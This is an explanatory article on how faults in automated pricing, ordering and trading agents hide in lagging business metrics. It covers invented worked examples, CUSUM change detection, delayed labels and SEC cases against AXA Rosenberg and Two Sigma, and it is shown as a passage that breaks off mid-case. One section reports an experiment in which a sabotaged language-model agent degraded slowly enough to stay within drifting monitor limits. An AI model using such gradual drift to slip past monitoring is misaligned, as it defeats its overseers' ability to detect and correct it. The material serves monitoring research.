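# Losses from Automated Agents That Show Up Only in Slow Business Metrics

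## What lagging metrics are and how automated losses hide in them

A lagging metric, or *lagging indicator*, is a measure that changes only after the harm has happened. Examples include quarterly revenue, profit margin and a fund's yearly return. Companies leave much of their pricing, purchasing, trading and refunding to software, and a fault in that software can lose money every day without crashing the program or producing an error message. The first sign may be a disappointing total months later, which gives little help in finding the cause.

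An invented grocery chain sells 100,000 kg of own-brand coffee a week at $12 a kilogram and buys it for $8 a kilogram from its supplier. Three programs run the coffee business. The first forecasts how much customers will buy at the usual price, the second orders stock to match the forecast, and the third sets the shelf price and cuts it when stock builds up. On Friday 2 January 2026, an update switches the first program's output from kilograms to pounds. Nobody changes the second program, so it still reads the number as kilograms. An accurate forecast of 100,000 kg now arrives as 220,000, and the second program orders 220,000 kg.

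The usual supplier can deliver only 120,000 kg a week, so the ordering program buys the other 100,000 kg on the open market at $13, a dollar above the shelf price. The warehouse fills, the third program cuts the price to $11, and customers buy 120,000 kg in response. The same thing happens every Friday after that.

Each of these programs is an *agent*, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An agent may be a fixed algorithm, a trained model or a system built on a language model, and the coffee figures would be the same in each case. Together the three form an *agent pipeline*, in which one agent's output becomes another's input. An engineer who tests them one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the forecast is accurate in pounds, the order matches the number received, and the price cut does raise sales. The fault is in the handover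 between the first two agents, which nobody at the chain is responsible for checking.

Now suppose the managers watch weekly coffee revenue, an *aggregate metric* (one number that sums or averages the results of many decisions). Revenue rises from $1.2 million to $1.32 million. Gross profit (sales minus what the sold coffee cost) falls from $400,000 to $360,000 a week, which looks like the normal cost of a promotion. Meanwhile, $1.3 million of overpriced coffee goes into the warehouse each week.

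A *leading indicator* is a measure meant to change before most of the harm has happened. Here the obvious candidate is stock divided by weekly sales. If the chain normally holds two weeks' worth of coffee, it holds nearly six weeks' worth by the end of January. This ratio is easy to compute, but it helps only if somebody checks it.

Until somebody does, the chain has a *silent failure*, a fault during which the system keeps running and no alarm reaches a person who can act on it. A failure is still silent if the warning sits in a log that nobody opens, or is emailed to a warehouse clerk who has no power over the orders.

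### Five steps from the fault to its end

It is tempting to talk about the delay as one stretch of time. It has five steps, and different people usually handle them.

| Step | At the grocery chain | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| The fault starts | The update switches the forecast to pounds | 0 |
| A trace of it exists somewhere | The purchasing log holds an order for 220,000 kg | 0 |
| Someone notices | An investor reads the quarterly report and asks why inventory has grown | 129 |
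| Someone attributes it | An engineer compares a forecast with an order and finds the wrong unit | 153 |
| Someone stops it | Corrected software goes live on Monday 8 June, one more Friday order too late | 157 |

*Detection latency* is the time from the start of a fault until someone knows that something is wrong, which is 129 days here. *Attribution* is the separate task of tracing the bad number to the fault that caused it. The investor who asks about inventory does not know that the fault involves pounds and kilograms.

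A company can be quick at one step and slow at the next. The chain records evidence of the fault within minutes, but nobody examines it for four months. If a warehouse manager ran out of shelf space on 12 January and complained the same day, detection latency would drop to ten days. But if the complaint then went to the three teams that own the three agents, and each team confirmed that its own agent worked, attribution could still take until summer.

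The size of the loss depends on the last step. Every Friday order includes 100,000 kg of coffee for which the chain paid $13 a kilogram and can expect to get back about $10, after selling costs of $1 a kilogram. That is a loss of $300,000 a week, not counting the thinner profit on the coffee it does sell. By the day the investor asks the question, nineteen orders have lost $5.7 million. Four more orders go out during the search for the cause and the wait for the software release, losing another $1.2 million.

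The chain could have saved most of that $1.2 million by reversing the last two steps in the table and suspending the ordering agent before looking for the cause. Managers who are not yet sure that anything is broken will be reluctant to do this, because somebody would then have to order the shops' coffee by hand.

A *hard limit* is a cap on spending, volume or exposure that stops the system without waiting for a person to decide. A limit of 150,000 kg on any single coffee order would have blocked the first bad order before anyone noticed a problem. It would also block a legitimate order of 160,000 kg before a holiday.

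The *false-alarm interval* is the average time between alarms when nothing is wrong. If it is too short, people stop responding to the alarms. The *review interval* is the time between scheduled checks of an automated system. The right length depends on how fast a fault loses money and how much a check costs.

### When the quarter's figures come out

The 129 days in the table come from the US reporting calendar. A US public company files a Form 10-Q, an unaudited report, for each of its first three quarters, and a Form 10-K for the full year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sets the deadlines by company size. The SEC currently gives companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares 40 days after a quarter ends to file the 10-Q, and smaller ones 45. The 10-K is due within 60 days of the end of the year for companies with at least $700 million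 of publicly held shares, 75 days for those with at least $75 million but less than $700 million, and 90 days for smaller ones.

There are 88 days from 2 January to 31 March, and the 40 days allowed for filing bring the total to 128. In 2026 the fortieth day fell on a Sunday, and deadlines that fall on a weekend move to the next business day. The law firm Willkie's calendar, *2026 SEC Filing and Financial Statement Staleness Dates for Calendar Year Companies* (2025), therefore lists the deadline as Monday 11 May, day 129.

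How long a fault takes to show up in a report depends heavily on when it starts. If the update had gone out on Friday 27 March, the March quarter would have contained a single bad order, which nobody would have spotted. The first report to cover a full quarter of bad orders was due on 10 August, 136 days after the start. A fault that begins on 2 October falls in the fourth quarter, for which companies file no 10-Q. Even a company in the largest class has until 1 March, 150 days after the fault began, to file its annual report.

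These are deadlines for telling the public. Many companies announce their headline figures before they file, and managers normally have monthly accounts well before that, so people inside the company have more chances to notice a loss than the deadlines suggest. They may still miss it, because a monthly total can hide a loss just as a quarterly one can. The chain's January accounts, for example, would show coffee revenue up by a tenth. US companies must also file a Form 8-K when certain events happen between quarters, but they can't report a fault they don't know about.

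Public reporting may become slower. A rule that the SEC (2026) proposed on 5 May would let public companies replace their quarterly reports with a half-yearly one, on a new Form 10-S. According to the fact sheet for *Semiannual Reporting*, the new form would require the same information as the 10-Q and allow the same 40 or 45 days for filing, counted from the end of the half-year. An auditor would review the figures but not audit them. If the coffee chain chose this option, its first report after the 2 January update would be due on 10 August. The outside investor could then ask about inventory on day 220. If nobody inside the company had caught the fault, the warehouse would have twelve or thirteen more bad orders by then.

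The SEC's semiannual reporting plan is still a proposal, and the commissioners would have to vote again on a final version. SEC rules have historically taken about 18 months to go from proposal to final rule, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Plan Advances to White House for Review* (2026). At that pace, the final vote would come around November 2027, though SEC chairman Paul Atkins has vowed to go faster. He argues that the change could save companies significant time and money.

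By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the SEC's plan, according to a count by the Ohio State accounting professor Tzachi Zach reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. In late November, when the plan was still a proposal, a group of Wharton professors argued against it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), contending that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

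A second proposal, which has had less attention, would reduce the number of companies whose controls are checked by an outside auditor. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) would raise the threshold for the largest category of company from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares, and abolish the middle category. Only 19.2% of public companies would then count as large, down from 35.4% now. The rest would no longer need an auditor to attest to their internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures meant to catch errors in the accounts. An auditor might well miss a mix-up between pounds and kilograms, but the attestation is one of the few occasions on which an outsider has to ask how the numbers are produced.

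### Why a bad purchase counts as an asset

On 2 January the chain pays $1.3 million for coffee from which it can expect to clear $1 million. It has lost $300,000 in any ordinary sense, but its accounts show no loss. Accountants enter stock at what it cost, so cash falls by $1.3 million, inventory rises by $1.3 million, and profit doesn't change. The chain deducts the cost of a kilogram from profit only when it sells that kilogram. If the cheaper coffee from the usual supplier goes to the shops first, the expensive coffee can stay in the warehouse, valued at $13 a kilogram, for as long as the fault continues.

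A *write-down* ends this. It is an accounting charge that records that an asset is worth less than its book value. For stock, accountants compare its cost with its net realizable value, which is the expected selling price minus the cost of selling. With a shelf price of $11 and selling costs of $1, the coffee's net realizable value is $10 a kilogram. By 31 March the chain has thirteen bad orders in the warehouse, totaling 1.3 million kg with a book value of $16.9 million. The write-down should be $3 a kilogram, or $3.9 million. Without a write-down, the only part of the loss that shows is a $520,000 fall in the quarter's gross profit.

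In principle, the company should therefore record the loss at the end of the first quarter under the accounting rules. But someone has to estimate the value of the expensive coffee specifically, and companies may in some circumstances compare cost and value for a whole category of stock at once. Most groceries sell for more than they cost, so the margin on the other products can offset the shortfall on the coffee, and the company then records no loss.

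The test is looser for long-lived assets such as machines or buildings. US rules require a charge only when the cash the company expects from the asset over its remaining life adds up to less than its book value, so the market price can fall well below book value before the company has to take a charge. Companies test goodwill, the premium they paid when they bought another business, once a year.

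A late write-down also makes a loss harder to trace to its cause. Suppose the chain doesn't revalue its coffee until June. The whole charge lands in the second quarter, so people will start by asking what went wrong in that quarter, even though the update went out on the second day of the first quarter.

An agent that refunds too much or overpays for advertising normally reduces profit in the same quarter, so the loss is delayed only until that quarter's results are reported. Mistakes by agents that buy goods, however, can stay on the balance sheet for months before they reduce profit.

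### Four ways a loss stays out of sight

A loss can reach the accounts on time and still escape attention, or never reach them at all:

1. The total may dilute it: $520,000 of missing coffee profit is hard to see in a chain that earns hundreds of millions, and how long it stays hard to see depends on how much the total jumps about anyway.
2. A gain somewhere else may offset it, so that a good quarter for frozen food leaves overall profit exactly where the managers expected it.
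3. A plausible outside explanation may be at hand, such as a poor harvest that has pushed up coffee prices everywhere, and then people notice the bad number and stop looking for its cause.
4. People outside the company may bear the cost, as customers do when a faulty pricing agent overcharges them, in which case the company's own accounts show no loss and may well show a better quarter.

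## How long a small fault takes to show in a total

How long a loss takes to show in a total depends on how much the total varies when nothing is wrong. Another invented company, an online retailer, lets agents set its prices and earns an average margin of $1 million a day. The daily margin varies with the weather, paydays and luck, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is $50,000. If the daily margins follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, they fall between $950,000 and $1.05 million on about two days in three.

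An update makes the pricing agent misread one supplier's price list, and the retailer starts selling that supplier's goods at cost. These goods account for 1% of the agent's decisions and 1% of the margin, so the average daily margin falls to $990,000. The retailer is losing $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, but the drop is only 0.2 standard deviations. On 42 days out of 100, the retailer still earns more than its old average.

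*Change detection* is the branch of statistics that deals with deciding whether an average has moved when readings arrive one at a time. The simplest alarm goes off after a single very bad day. If managers will accept one false alarm a year, they can set the alarm at $861,000, because a healthy retailer falls below that level about one day in 365. The faulty one falls below it about one day in 200, so on average the fault runs for 200 days and costs $2 million before the alarm goes off. A more sensitive alarm at $900,000 would go off every 28 days with the fault and every 44 days without it, so managers couldn't tell from the alarms whether there was a fault.

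### The cumulative-sum test

An alarm that looks at one day at a time throws away the evidence of all the days before. E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published a better method in 1954, the *cumulative-sum test* or CUSUM. At the end of each day, the retailer would do the following:

1. Work out the shortfall, which is $1 million minus the day's margin.
2. Subtract an allowance of $5,000, half the daily loss that the managers want to catch.
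3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it has gone negative.
4. Raise the alarm if the running total is above a threshold.

If the running total starts at zero, a day with a margin of $940,000 is $60,000 short of $1 million, and subtracting the daily allowance of $5,000 brings the total to $55,000. The next day's margin of $990,000 adds $5,000, for a total of $60,000. A margin of $1.02 million on the third day then reduces the total by $25,000, to $35,000.

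While the retailer is healthy, an average day takes $5,000 off the total, which is reset to zero whenever it would go negative. Once the fault starts, an average day adds $5,000. The reset matters because a negative total would only mean that recent days looked normal, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides. Without the reset, a run of good months would push the total far below zero, and a later fault would have to make up that difference before it showed. The reset also helps engineers find the cause, because the last day the total stood at zero gives an estimate of when the fault began. They can start with the updates released around then.

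In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed a strict way to judge a test like CUSUM, by its average delay in the worst case over every possible date of the change and every possible history before it. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay when the false-alarm interval is very long, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that George Moustakides later proved CUSUM exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. Both results assume that the readings are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. Under those assumptions, no software that sees only the daily total can do better than CUSUM in the worst case.

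### What one false alarm a year costs in delay

Let δ be the size of the drop in standard deviations and h the threshold in the same units, with the allowance set at δ/2. David Siegmund, another statistician, published approximations in 1985 for the false-alarm interval and the average delay, and Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024) use them in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*. With b = h + 1.166, they come to:

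False-alarm interval ≈ (e^(δb) − δb − 1) / (δ²/2)

Mean delay ≈ (e^(−δb) + δb − 1) / (δ²/2)

Both answers are in days if there is one reading a day. The 1.166 is a correction, needed because the running total moves in daily jumps and usually overshoots the threshold.

For the retailer, δ is 0.2 and δ²/2 is 0.02. A false-alarm interval of 365 days requires b = 11.84, so h is 10.67 standard deviations, or about $533,000. The mean delay is (0.094 + 2.367 − 1) / 0.02, or 73 days. By then the fault has cost $730,000, compared with $2 million with the single-day alarm. A table in Bourazas's slides gives a threshold of 10.722 for an interval of 370 days, and Siegmund's formula gives practically the same number.

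The 73-day figure applies when the running total is at zero as the fault begins, which is the worst case. On many days the total is already somewhat above zero by chance, and a fault that begins then triggers the alarm sooner.

These figures are also correct only if the managers guessed the size of the fault correctly when they chose the allowance. A common default allowance is half a standard deviation, which suits a drop of one standard deviation. With that allowance and the same false-alarm interval, the retailer's fault would take about 106 days to find.

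A shorter formula for the delay divides the logarithm of the false-alarm interval by δ²/2. For the retailer this gives ln(365) / 0.02, or 295 days, which is four times too long. The derivation in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) helps explain why. It starts from a guarantee that the false-alarm interval is longer than e raised to the threshold (measured on a suitable scale), but for small drops the real interval is far longer than that. Managers who set their threshold from the guarantee would get one false alarm every 62 years instead of one a year, and would wait much longer to detect a real drop. The formula works reasonably well for a drop of two standard deviations, but poorly for the small drops that a company total usually shows.

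### The same fault in a quarterly figure

Now suppose nobody runs a daily test and the managers wait for the quarter to end. If the fault lasts all 90 days, the retailer earns $89.1 million instead of $90 million. Random scatter grows only with the square root of the number of days, so the standard deviation of the quarterly total is $50,000 × √90, or about $474,000. The missing $900,000 is 1.9 standard deviations. A manager who knew the true average and questioned every quarter more than two standard deviations below it would catch the fault slightly less than half the time.

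Managers don't know the true average exactly, so they compare the quarter with a forecast. If the forecast is 3% too low, the error is $2.7 million, three times the loss, and the retailer would report a quarter well above expectations while the fault continued.

Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a 3% forecast error grows as fast as the loss and stays three times as large. Over a full year the loss reaches $3.65 million, or 3.8 standard deviations of the yearly total, which would be easy to detect if the forecast were exact.

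The daily test also depends on knowing the normal margin, though less obviously. If the managers estimate it from the previous 90 days, they will typically be off by about $5,300, which is as large as the allowance. If their estimate is $5,000 too high, the test gives a false alarm every 140 days instead of once a year, and if it is $5,000 too low, the average delay rises from 73 days to 140.

### Looking at one segment

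The retailer would do much better to watch parts of the business separately instead of the total. Suppose it divides the business into 100 equal segments, one for each supplier, so that each has an average margin of $10,000 a day. If the segments vary independently, each has a standard deviation of $5,000, because the squares of the standard deviations add up. The fault wipes out one segment's entire $10,000 margin, which is a drop of two standard deviations for that segment.

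To keep the whole company at one false alarm a year, each of the hundred tests may raise only one in 36,500 days, or a century. This limit slows the tests only a little. With δ at 2, Siegmund's formula gives a b of 5.60, a threshold of about $22,000 and a mean delay of 5.1 days. If the managers knew in advance which segment to watch, and ran only that test with one false alarm a year, the mean delay would still be 2.8 days.

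| Average time between false alarms in the whole company | Delay when testing the total | Lost by then | Delay when testing 100 segments | Lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16 days | $160,000 | 3.9 days | $39,000 |
| 91 days | 34 days | $340,000 | 4.4 days | $44,000 |
| 1 year | 73 days | $730,000 | 5.1 days | $51,000 |
| 10 years | 169 days | $1.69 million | 6.3 days | $63,000 |

Managers who monitor only the company's total have to choose between monthly false alarms and losing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Monitoring the segment nearly removes this tradeoff, because they can find the fault within a week with only one false alarm in ten years.

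Meta's FBDetect system looks for small losses on a large scale, though of processor time instead of money. It watches about 800,000 series of measurements for signs that a software change has made something slower. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *FBDetect* that one of Meta's platforms has around 800 such slowdowns a year, and that the median one raises processor use by only 0.048%. About a tenth raise it by 0.01% or less, and even those would together have wasted some 4,000 servers. A rise of 0.005% in a service's total processor use is practically invisible, but if it comes from a single subroutine that takes up 0.1% of that total, the subroutine's own use has risen by 5%.

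Small segments can also produce false alarms. In the paper, 34% of the apparent slowdowns in individual subroutines arose because programmers had moved code from one subroutine to another. FBDetect therefore checks whether the larger unit around the subroutine has slowed too. Similarly, if the retailer's shoppers switched from one supplier's coffee to another's, one segment would fall and another would rise, but the company would have lost nothing. Such switching would also push each segment's noise above the $5,000 in the example, because it adds variation that cancels out in the total.

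The segments also have to match the fault. A pricing fault that hits one supplier stands out when the retailer divides its sales by supplier. If it divides them by region, and the supplier sells equally well everywhere, each of 100 regions loses $100 a day, or 0.02 standard deviations, and the extra tests don't help. Since nobody knows in advance what the sales affected by the next fault will have in common, a company would need to divide the same sales in several ways. This adds little delay, because delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, but someone still has to build and maintain them.

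Very small segments can have no data. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that a rare category may have no cases in a short window, which makes its error rate zero divided by zero. Monitoring software often records this as 0 or 1 by default, so the dashboard shows a false jump.

### Where the calculation breaks down

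The worked example makes the tests look better than they would in practice, partly because it treats each day's scatter as independent of the day before. In a real business, a good day often follows another good day, and this correlation can make false alarms much more frequent. In an example from Bourazas, a test designed for one false alarm in 200 readings produces one in 38 when neighboring readings have a correlation of 0.5.

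The usual remedy is to predict each day from the previous one and run the test on the prediction errors. This reduces the false alarms but weakens the signal, because after the first day the prediction already includes part of the drop caused by the fault. If the retailer's daily margin had a day-to-day correlation of 0.5 and the same standard deviation as before, the drop in the prediction errors would be about 0.12 standard deviations instead of 0.2. The average delay on the company total would rise from 73 days to about 123.

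Seasons cause a similar problem. Comparing each Tuesday with the previous Tuesday removes the weekly pattern, but after seven days the fault affects both sides of the comparison and no longer shows. Comparing each day with the same day last year keeps the fault visible for a full year. However, this combines the scatter of two days, which raises the delay to about 103 days, and it works only if the managers know how much the business should have grown over that year. An error of one percentage point in the growth rate is as large as the fault.

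Real production data have many brief disturbances too. Yoon and colleagues found that typical change-detection algorithms would have a false-positive rate of 99.7% at Meta, because of server failures, maintenance, traffic spikes and other events that pass within seconds or hours. FBDetect waits to check whether a change goes away by itself. On Meta's largest platform, the setting for the smallest slowdowns uses four hours of data and then another six, with measurements from half a million servers. A retailer with one margin figure per segment per day would have to wait much longer to rule out a passing disturbance.

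No test on the total can find a loss that is offset by a gain elsewhere. At the hedge fund Two Sigma, for example, altered models cost some funds money while others gained. Tests on individual segments can still find the fault if the gain falls in a different segment from the loss.

### Faults that grow and baselines that move

The delays so far all assume a fault that starts at full size, but many faults grow gradually. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, note that gradual changes in a model's environment often cause large falls in accuracy that nobody notices. A slow fault is particularly hard to find when the company keeps updating the baseline it compares results against.

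Suppose the retailer's fault costs $100 on the first day, $200 on the second and so on, and the managers compare each day with the average of the previous 30. The fault never adds more than $1,550 to the difference, which is 0.03 standard deviations. After a year the retailer is losing $36,500 a day, but the comparison shows no more of the loss than it did in the second month.

A baseline that is fixed once causes trouble when agents learn from one another, because their normal behavior changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five language-model agents that asked one another questions and stored the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The paper condensed the group's behavior into one number per step and set alarm limits around it. When the limits were fixed using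 steps 100 to 300, ordinary learning soon moved the number outside them and repeatedly set off the alarm. Limits based on the most recent 200 steps eliminated most of these false alarms.

Then they sabotaged one agent so that it gave a meaningless stock reply increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. When the change took 10 steps, the alarm went off several times in a row. When it took 800 steps, the limits drifted with the group, which stayed largely within them, while the other agents' accuracy fell slowly and settled at a lower level. The researchers conjecture that every monitor has this tradeoff between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow sabotage. Their experiment was small and the sabotage was deliberate, but an accidental fault that spread at the same speed would have shifted the limits in the same way.

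Managers of a pricing and ordering pipeline would probably want both kinds of baseline. The moving one catches sudden faults with few false alarms. With a fixed one, perhaps last year's margin for each segment, someone would at least have to explain any difference.

Faults are also harder to detect in agents built on language models, because much of their output is text. Classic tests require knowing how the readings were distributed before the change, and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that this is impractical for free-form inputs and outputs. It uses a test that controls the false-alarm interval without that knowledge. More things can also change than in a fixed algorithm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model itself, the documents it retrieves, its tools, its users' feedback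 and its rules on what to refuse. A provider can change some of these without anyone at the retailer touching the pipeline.

### Outcomes that arrive late

So far the retailer has known each day's margin by the end of the day, but the outcomes of many decisions can't be known that soon. A card payment that looks fine today may turn out to be fraudulent when the customer disputes it weeks later. Machine-learning researchers call the true outcome of a decision its *label*, and much of the recent work on monitoring deals with labels that come late. The wait adds to the detection latency. If labels took 90 days to arrive, the segment test would need 95 days instead of 5, and the fault would cost about $950,000 instead of $51,000.

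Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who work at Mastercard, report in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* that card fraud labels arrive one to six months after the payment. They call this wait the blind period. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates the effect of label delays on monitoring a model that makes mental-health predictions. An alarm was set to go off if the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the model began to deteriorate, but with delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off during the simulation.

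A company can watch the inputs in the meantime. If the average order value doubles or a new country appears in the data, a program can detect it the same day. But a model can go wrong while its inputs look the same. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 card transactions by altering the data and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring caught every change that affected the inputs, but none that changed only which transactions were fraudulent. No refinement of the method would fix that, because such a change can't be seen in the data without labels. Fraudsters who learn to imitate ordinary customers produce this kind of change on purpose.

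Changes in the inputs are often harmless, so an alarm on every one would soon annoy people. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to pick out the harmful changes by checking how far several models disagree about the new data. Their method raised few alarms over harmless changes, on standard test data and on records from a large internal-medicine dataset.

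Sethi and colleagues train a second, more complex model to predict when the fraud model will be wrong. They tested it on two sets of Mastercard data, each with a six-month test period. In both, the new method detected the deterioration in month 4, one month before the best of the older methods. By month 6, false positives in the transaction data had risen by 201%, while the second model estimated a rise of 170%. A month's head start is useful in card fraud, but the fraud model had already been running for more than three months. The second model also uses only the same inputs as the first, so neither would detect a new kind of fraud that leaves those inputs unchanged.

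Some labels never arrive, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Wrongly rejecting good customers creates no bad loans, so the measured accuracy of an agent that does this may look excellent. For cases that are still pending, Prati and de Faria use the model's own probabilities in place of the missing labels. A payment that the model considers 10% likely to be fraudulent counts as a tenth of a fraud until the outcome is known. This helped in some of their tests on real data and only partly in others. It relies on the model's probabilities being accurate, which is doubtful in a model that may be going wrong.

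The more dependable approach is to pay for some labels early. For example, the retailer could have a person check 50 randomly chosen refunds a day instead of waiting for complaints. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of true labels with many guesses by another model, and uses the true labels to correct the bias in the guesses. The method's limit on false alarms holds even if the guesses are bad. In case studies that included monitoring a language model, it was more accurate and more timely than existing methods.

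The alarm tracks the average error since deployment, which introduces another form of dilution. Suppose a refund agent works well for a year, then its error rate rises by two percentage points, and the company tolerates a rise of only one. The average will not exceed that limit until the agent has been faulty for a full year. Restarting the average every month would avoid this delay, but each restart discards the evidence collected so far, which makes a small fault harder to detect.

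Some faults can be caught before the outcome is known, because the agent's run contains the evidence. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies Page's test to how surprising each step is while the agent is still working. It also checks that every figure the agent states can be traced to a tool result. This check could catch an invented refund amount within seconds. It would do little to catch the misread price list, because the agent would be quoting a real figure from the document but misinterpreting it.

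## Trading model failures reconstructed by regulators

The coffee chain and the online retailer are invented because companies rarely publish the full history of a fault. Regulators sometimes publish that history. When the SEC settles a case against a firm, its order describes what went wrong, often with dates and dollar amounts. Its orders against the money managers AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma describe problems that lasted about two years. The SEC also issued an order against the broker Knight Capital over a problem that lasted 45 minutes and cost more than the other two combined.

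### AXA Rosenberg: decimals read as percentages

AXA Rosenberg invested money for institutions and used a computer model to make the decisions largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes what was in effect an agent pipeline with three parts. The Alpha Model evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated the risk of holding each stock, including *common factor risks*, which many stocks share, for example because they belong to the same industry or country. The Optimizer balanced the two models' results and recommended a portfolio for each client.

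Some parts of the Risk Model reported their results in decimals and others in percentages, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals before comparing them. A new version that went live in April 2007 did not convert them. A risk of 8%, sent as 0.08, would then count as 0.08%, a hundredth of its real size. The Optimizer therefore gave almost no weight to the danger of holding too many stocks from one industry. The coffee chain's mix-up between pounds and kilograms was the same kind of mistake, and it also occurred where one program passed data to another.

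Two programmers wrote the code for the handover, and nobody independent checked it. The firm ran simulations before the release, but they didn't reveal the error. That isn't very surprising, since a portfolio with too many oil stocks is still valid and can do well as long as oil does.

Clients could see disappointing returns and too much money in certain industries, and they complained about both. But the fault persisted through the financial crisis, when weak returns were unsurprising, and the SEC found that the fault accounted for only part of the underperformance.

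Few clients could have identified the fault from returns alone within 26 months, even though some portfolios must have lost much more than the average. The total loss works out to an average of about $357,000 per affected portfolio, spread over roughly two and a half years. Suppose a client had $10 million invested, and the standard deviation of its yearly return relative to the benchmark was about three percentage points. At the average rate of loss, the shortfall would have taken nearly 18 years to reach two standard deviations. For a client with $100 million, it would have taken more than 1,700 years.

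The concentration in certain industries was a better clue, because anyone could see it in the list of holdings without waiting for returns. By the beginning of 2009, a team in London had started testing the model in response to the complaints. The team did not get close to the error until August.

An employee had already found the error in June 2009 while helping to build the next version of the Risk Model. The employee compared the new version with the existing one, noticed unexpected results, and traced them to the missing conversion within the month. The error had gone unnoticed for 26 months, and it came to light because the firm happened to be replacing the part of the model it affected.

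### Nine months of silence

The employee wanted to fix the error immediately, but Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, refused. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), he said the correction should wait for the new Risk Model and told everyone who knew about the error not to tell anyone else, even the chief investment officer. He had written the original model and owned or controlled 21% of the group. Only he and a small circle of trusted colleagues had full access to the code, so outsiders could not easily check what they said about it.

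In early September, as the London team got close to finding the error, some of the employees who knew about it admitted that it existed. On 24 September the investment committee approved a change that fixed it for portfolios managed in the United States, though some members didn't know the change was a repair. The fix reached the other portfolios in late October and early November. In between, a director asked Rosenberg about the model's performance at a board meeting, and he answered that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

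The chief executive learned of the error in late November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him. An internal investigation then ran from late December to mid-March. The firm informed the SEC on 31 March 2010, at the end of the day its examiners arrived for an inspection. It told its clients on 15 April, about nine and a half months after the error was first discovered.

The firm's rules already required staff to report any breakdown in risk management that cost $25,000, or might cost $100,000, to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel. This error cost more than 8,000 times the lower threshold. But the people who knew about it made only rudimentary estimates of its effect, so they had no dollar amount to compare with the thresholds.

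The consulting firm Cornerstone Research later estimated the loss at $216,806,864 across 608 of the group's 1,421 client portfolios. For each month, it estimated how much extra common factor risk the error might have added to a portfolio, how that risk affected the return, and what the missing money would have earned if reinvested. The total covers only the portfolios that lost money. An accidental bet on an industry makes money when the industry does well, so some of the other 813 portfolios may have gained.

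When the SEC (2011) announced its case against Rosenberg, it wrote that the failure to tell clients about the error until April 2010 had caused them $217 million in losses. That explanation can't be right, because most of the loss must have happened before anyone knew about the error. If the loss built up evenly, only 10% to 14% of it, or $22 million to $30 million, occurred between the discovery and the repairs. The continued failure to tell clients after early November delayed their money but caused no further trading losses.

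AXA Rosenberg repaid the full amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg himself paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The firm also had to hire an independent compliance consultant, set up an anonymous reporting channel and bring the research center that wrote the model under the same internal controls as the rest of the group. In a statement, AXA Rosenberg expressed deep regret and listed new managers and additional risk controls.

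An SEC official also recommended that compliance staff, who make sure that a firm follows the rules, help develop investment models. The law firm Cadwalader was skeptical in *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011). It found it unclear what skills compliance staff could bring to a complex model and suggested that they would be more useful managing the overall process of identifying risks. It also suspected that the SEC had judged the investment firm's procedures inadequate partly in hindsight, because the error had lasted so long.

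Cadwalader's doubt seems justified for the first 26 months. Two specialists had written the code and simulations had failed to expose the error, so a compliance officer would probably have missed it too. A third programmer told to check the units might well have caught it. The doubt seems less justified for the nine months of silence, because getting bad news to the chief executive requires no knowledge of optimizers. A compliance officer at the June meeting could have pointed to the $25,000 rule.

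### Two Sigma: a loss inside a gain

The hedge fund manager Two Sigma combined forecasts from many models to decide what to buy and sell. Combining models helps most when their forecasts differ, so each model had parameters that kept it from duplicating the others. Between November 2021 and August 2023, someone changed these parameters in 14 models already in use, making them largely copy other models' forecasts.

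If a fund averages ten forecasts with equal weight and someone secretly changes two of the models to copy a third, the third model's forecast gets 30% of the weight instead of 10%, and the fund bets far more on it than its managers intended. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a developer's changes to models led Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

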